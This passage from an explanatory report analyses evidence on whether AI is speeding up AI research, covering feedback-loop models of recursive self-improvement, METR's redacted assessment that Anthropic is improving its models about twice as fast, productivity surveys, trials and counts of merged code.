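Loss and capability did not speed up at the same time either. The ECI began rising faster in late 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI notes that within those few months developers used more reinforcement learning, had models reason in writing, and used more computation for each answer. When loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, the highest ECI score kept rising by the same 14 points a year. This comparison is loose because the highest score can belong to any company's model, but it is still evidence that the sevenfold acceleration in loss was not a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.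 Better pretraining may have made up for slowing gains from reinforcement learning, in which case overall progress would have slowed without the faster fall in loss.

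## METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic

Published scores and losses cannot show how much of an AI company's progress came from its own AI systems. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until October 2025, and that using AI in research probably caused most of the speed-up. No other study has measured so directly whether AI progress reinforces itself. Interpreting the estimate requires a theory of how strong the feedback must be to keep progress accelerating.

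### How strong the feedback must be

AI that improves AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. Some people use the term for any such feedback, and others only for a process that runs without humans. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the dispute by asking whether progress would keep speeding up if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing.

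Their model is a version of the idea production function, with algorithmic efficiency as the technology. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort that raises efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues attach rough numbers to the steps of this loop, measuring capability in ECI points:

- 1% more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%.
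- 1% more efficiency raises the capability score by about 0.065 points.
- Each additional point raises research effort by x%, where x is the least certain of the three numbers.

One pass through the loop therefore turns a 1% increase in research effort into a further increase of 0.065·x%. Progress accelerates without outside help if that further increase exceeds 1%, which requires x to be at least about 15.

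The result of one trip, r, works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of their gains from coding agents to estimate that x is about 9, which makes r about 0.59. An initial 1% of extra research effort leads to another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. In the long run, feedback of this strength would make algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast as they would from outside inputs alone, but progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing. A company whose progress has doubled in speed may therefore still be well below the threshold.

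The table compares a case just below the threshold with one just above it. Algorithmic efficiency takes eight months to double the first time, and the numbers of staff and chips are fixed from the start. For simplicity, doubling research effort doubles progress, and existing algorithms make new ones neither easier nor harder to find.

| | Each point adds 14% to research effort (r ≈ 0.9) | Each point adds 17% to research effort (r ≈ 1.1) |
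|---|---|---|
| Efficiency after one year | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Efficiency after two years | 7.0 times | 9.4 times |
| Efficiency after five years | 74 times | 1,070 times |
| Time taken by the eleventh doubling | 16 months | 4 months |

In the second case, efficiency would reach infinity in just under ten years if no new limit took over. But after one year the two cases differ by only about 4%, much less than the error in any estimate of algorithmic efficiency. So no one can tell from a short record of progress which side of the threshold a company is on, even if its outside inputs are fixed.

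The estimate that r is below 1 also depends heavily on the first step of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so each 1% increase in effort has raised efficiency by 1%. But they cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scales, to tenfold a year, for all training methods together. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort tripled, the threshold for x would fall to about 7, below their estimate of 9. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 18.

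The figure of 9 may be too high. The best ECI scores have been rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of 9% per point would more than triple research output every year. If better models raised output by only 50% in a year, x would be about 3 and r about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and see signs that x is rising. In a METR note on the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

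### Feedback through money

Revenue from more capable models can also pay for more chips and data. When several loops run at once, looking at one product is no longer enough. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) developed a general method for such cases, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. The method lists how strongly each stock, such as algorithms, training chips or data, affects the growth of every other stock. These effects form a matrix, and progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

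In the simplest case, growth accelerates if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1. Suppose the loop through better algorithms has a strength of 0.6. Revenue spent on training chips and data adds 0.3, and revenue spent on experiments and running AI researchers adds 0.2. The total is 1.1, so growth accelerates, even though no channel could sustain this alone.

Cunningham and colleagues leave feedback loops that run through money out of their calculation, partly because they expect those loops to work more slowly. They also note that investors, rather than customers, still finance most of the AI companies' spending. Investors who pay for chips because models have improved are also part of the loop, but only while they expect a return.

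### What could weaken the loop

The strength of the feedback can change. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process by 90% lowers the total cost by 45%, and making it free would lower the total by 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts and expect them because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others.

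The computing needed for experiments is another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. AI systems can propose and program experiments, but running them still requires chips. If every additional idea needs a test of the same size, ten times as many AI researchers with the same chips will run the same number of tests. The shortage of chips matters less if better researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller tests.

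In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to determine whether computing and labour are substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other, or complements, meaning that research needs both. When computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries, companies use more of it per researcher. A large shift suggests that the two are substitutes, and a small shift suggests that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu found substitutes when they counted all research computing alike, but complements when they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models.

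The same data can support both results. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to salaries, and companies respond by using four times as much of it per researcher. By the first method, they reacted strongly to the price. But suppose the leading models also need four times as much computation as before. A full-size experiment then costs twice as much relative to a salary, and each researcher still runs the same number of them. By the second method, companies did not react at all to the doubling in the price of an experiment.

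Which method is better depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in efficiency appear only at large scale, which favours the second method and so implies a tighter limit on the feedback. But companies may also run large experiments because they have enough chips to do so, and might learn nearly as much from smaller ones if chips were scarce. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

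Each round of feedback takes time, even when the feedback is strong, as in Ord's example of the microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year, with nine months for research and three for a training run that nobody can shorten. If each generation halves the research time for the next, successive generations take 12, 7.5, 5.3 and 4.1 months, approaching three. At most four generations then fit into a year, so capability stays finite at every date. Training time limits the number of generations but not the gain from each, so progress could still be extremely fast. Some improvements, such as better software for running experiments, need no new training run, and a round of feedback through these can take days.

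### What METR was allowed to see and publish

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the records it received. They included:

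- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- training computation, staff numbers and spending on AI agents;
- staff surveys, counts of code and documents on research that AI did by itself.

METR also held about fifteen interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose the removals. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work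 harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Anthropic had reasons to want both a high and a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But it had also committed itself to stricter security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

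In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that it had not reached that line. It was less certain in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic acknowledged the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version therefore leaned towards the lower figure, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to exaggerate its acceleration.

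### How firm the doubling is

The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

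The confidence interval assumes one way of analysing the scores. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also says its estimate could be too high, partly because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to an ordinary pace would look like acceleration.

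The evidence for a lasting change in pace also comes largely from unreleased models, whose scores outsiders cannot reproduce. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Training of the three newest finished between July and October 2026. As Mowshowitz points out, the scores of the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and growth at the old rate otherwise. The unreleased models' scores rule out that explanation.

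The highest score on the public ECI kept rising at the same pace while the AECI sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Different tasks, unreleased models and catching up with competitors could each explain part of the difference between the two trends.

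An acceleration limited to programming could still matter a great deal for the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills most of the economy needs. Only the narrow skills have to improve for the loop to run. AI companies could improve algorithms ever faster while their models improved slowly at work that is hard to check, such as managing people. METR is less certain how far the doubling extends to such work, because the AECI consists mostly of tasks with verifiable answers.

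### Why METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation, the simplest form of investment, did not cause the acceleration. If training computation kept growing at its old rate, all of the additional speed came from something else.

As a rough calculation, suppose training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined effect of 15-fold. For capability to rise 1.9 times as fast, the combined effect would have to reach about 170-fold a year. If computation still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold instead of threefold. Anthropic's actual rates are not public and may be quite different, but the example shows why METR had expected diminishing returns and dependence on chips to make a large acceleration unlikely. A company could make a jump this large by finding much better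 training methods, but the size of the jump is also a reason to suspect that the index reflects improvements in programming that do not extend to everything else.

METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and METR thinks AI's share has grown since. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. However, duration alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because the record covers only a year and a backlog of unapplied research could have produced nine months of rapid progress at OpenAI. METR may have had stronger reasons, but Anthropic removed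 most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version.

A company can use AI to get more research done by running a better model or by spending more on chips to run the model it already has. Only the first is feedback from capability. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic's use of agents grew at anything like that rate, a large part of AI's contribution came from a one-time shift of chips towards agents, which is limited because the share cannot exceed 100%. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents, but the published findings do not separate the contribution of better models from that of more spending.

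So far, AI has mainly helped Anthropic's researchers work faster and has made few important contributions by itself. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. As long as people are needed at these stages, speeding up the rest of the work can speed up the whole process only to a limited extent. METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

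METR also looked for evidence that algorithms, data or chips for training and experiments would hold back progress in the next twelve months. It found no significant obstacle, which counts against the tighter of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, at least in the short run. But METR's view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also removed this analysis.

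### Surveys of people who use AI

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's internal chat system, those using its most capable unreleased model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what they reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

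The second reason alone could explain most of the gap between 12 and 2. Suppose AI makes tasks that take up half of a project's working time 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next, takes as long as before. The whole project then runs 1.85 times as fast, and it would run only twice as fast even if AI made the first half instantaneous. A twelvefold gain for individual employees is therefore compatible with a twofold gain for the company. A threefold gain on three-quarters of the work would also double the company's speed, and the polls cannot distinguish these cases.

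Earlier surveys had similar problems. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Taken literally, this would mean that AI was worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes that as very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had already advised Anthropic to survey more people, change how it framed the questions and offer more finely graded answers.

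METR's own survey of technical workers found smaller effects. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR (2026) suspects that the highest estimates were exaggerated. METR employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered an earlier METR experiment in which people had misjudged how AI affected their speed.

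### The 2025 trial and its successor

That experiment was a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had reduced it by 20%.

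The trial is still the clearest evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. It is weak evidence of the size of the effect in late 2026, because it used the tools of early 2025 and a small group of programmers who knew their projects well, which left AI less to add. The programmers' error was too small to explain the polls at Anthropic. They thought AI made them about 1.25 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the 12 in the Anthropic polls by 1.5 still leaves 8. But people may misjudge their speed by a larger factor when agents do most of the work, because they can no longer easily imagine how long the work would have taken them without AI.

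METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Its progress report (METR, 2026) concluded that AI now probably speeds programmers up, but that the trial's design was no longer reliable. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they declined to take part or left out the tasks for which they most wanted its help. The remaining tasks were those on which AI made the least difference, so the trial would have understated its effect. Any trial that compares work with and without AI now has this problem, which gets worse as the tools improve.

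### Eight times as much code

Counts of code don't depend on people's estimates of their own speed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged (added to a shared project) eight times as much finished code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output.

His argument starts from the fact that coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on other work, and each unit of research needs a fixed amount of both. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and produce twice as much research and twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code is impossible under these assumptions, so researchers must be using code in place of other work, for example by trying out an idea instead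 of thinking it through. In standard economic models, people who freely make that choice must gain a good deal from it.

The weak point in Kwa's argument is his assumption that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Agents can write ten lines where a person would write three, and people accept less valuable changes when code takes almost no effort to produce. One reply to Kwa describes a team that now tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with his conclusion. Counting lines of code has the same flaw as counting scientific papers, because AI has made both easier to produce. Eightfold growth shows that Anthropic's staff use agents heavily, but not how much faster their research goes.

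### How to separate feedback from investment

The clearest test would be to stop increasing the number of researchers, the chips for training and experiments, and the spending on agents, and see whether progress slows. If the loop is near the threshold, this test would take years to give an answer, as the example at the start of this section shows. Measuring the strength of each step in the loop would be quicker.

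Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without revealing their methods. Three items matter most:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company;
- how research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents;
- what share of technical advances AI produces.

The first two would show how much progress each additional unit of research effort produces. None of the three directly shows how much a more capable model adds to research effort (x above). To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of the gains from additional capability.

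Such a trial could avoid the problem that ended METR's repeat study by comparing two models instead of AI with no AI. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the model from six months earlier, with the same staff and chips for experiments. Within each group, it could give half the teams a normal budget for running agents and the other half four times as much. Comparing the two models at the same budget would measure feedback from capability, while comparing the two budgets with the same model would measure the effect of spending more on agents.

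Cunningham and colleagues' model also gives the required size of the first difference. At 14 points a year, AI models six months apart differ by seven points. If each point must add about 15% to research effort, the newer model would have to make a team's research effort nearly three times as large to reach the threshold. An increase of 30% would put x at about 4 and r at about 0.24, far too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

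The difficult part would be measuring what the teams achieve. Counting code or experiments would repeat the weaknesses of the existing evidence, so the company would need an outcome such as the training computation saved at a fixed level of performance. Teams using the newer model would also pass some of its benefits to the others through shared code and results, which would make the two models look more alike than they are. And a company competing with others would have to withhold its best model from some of its researchers for months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would again be opinions, but they would at least address the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.
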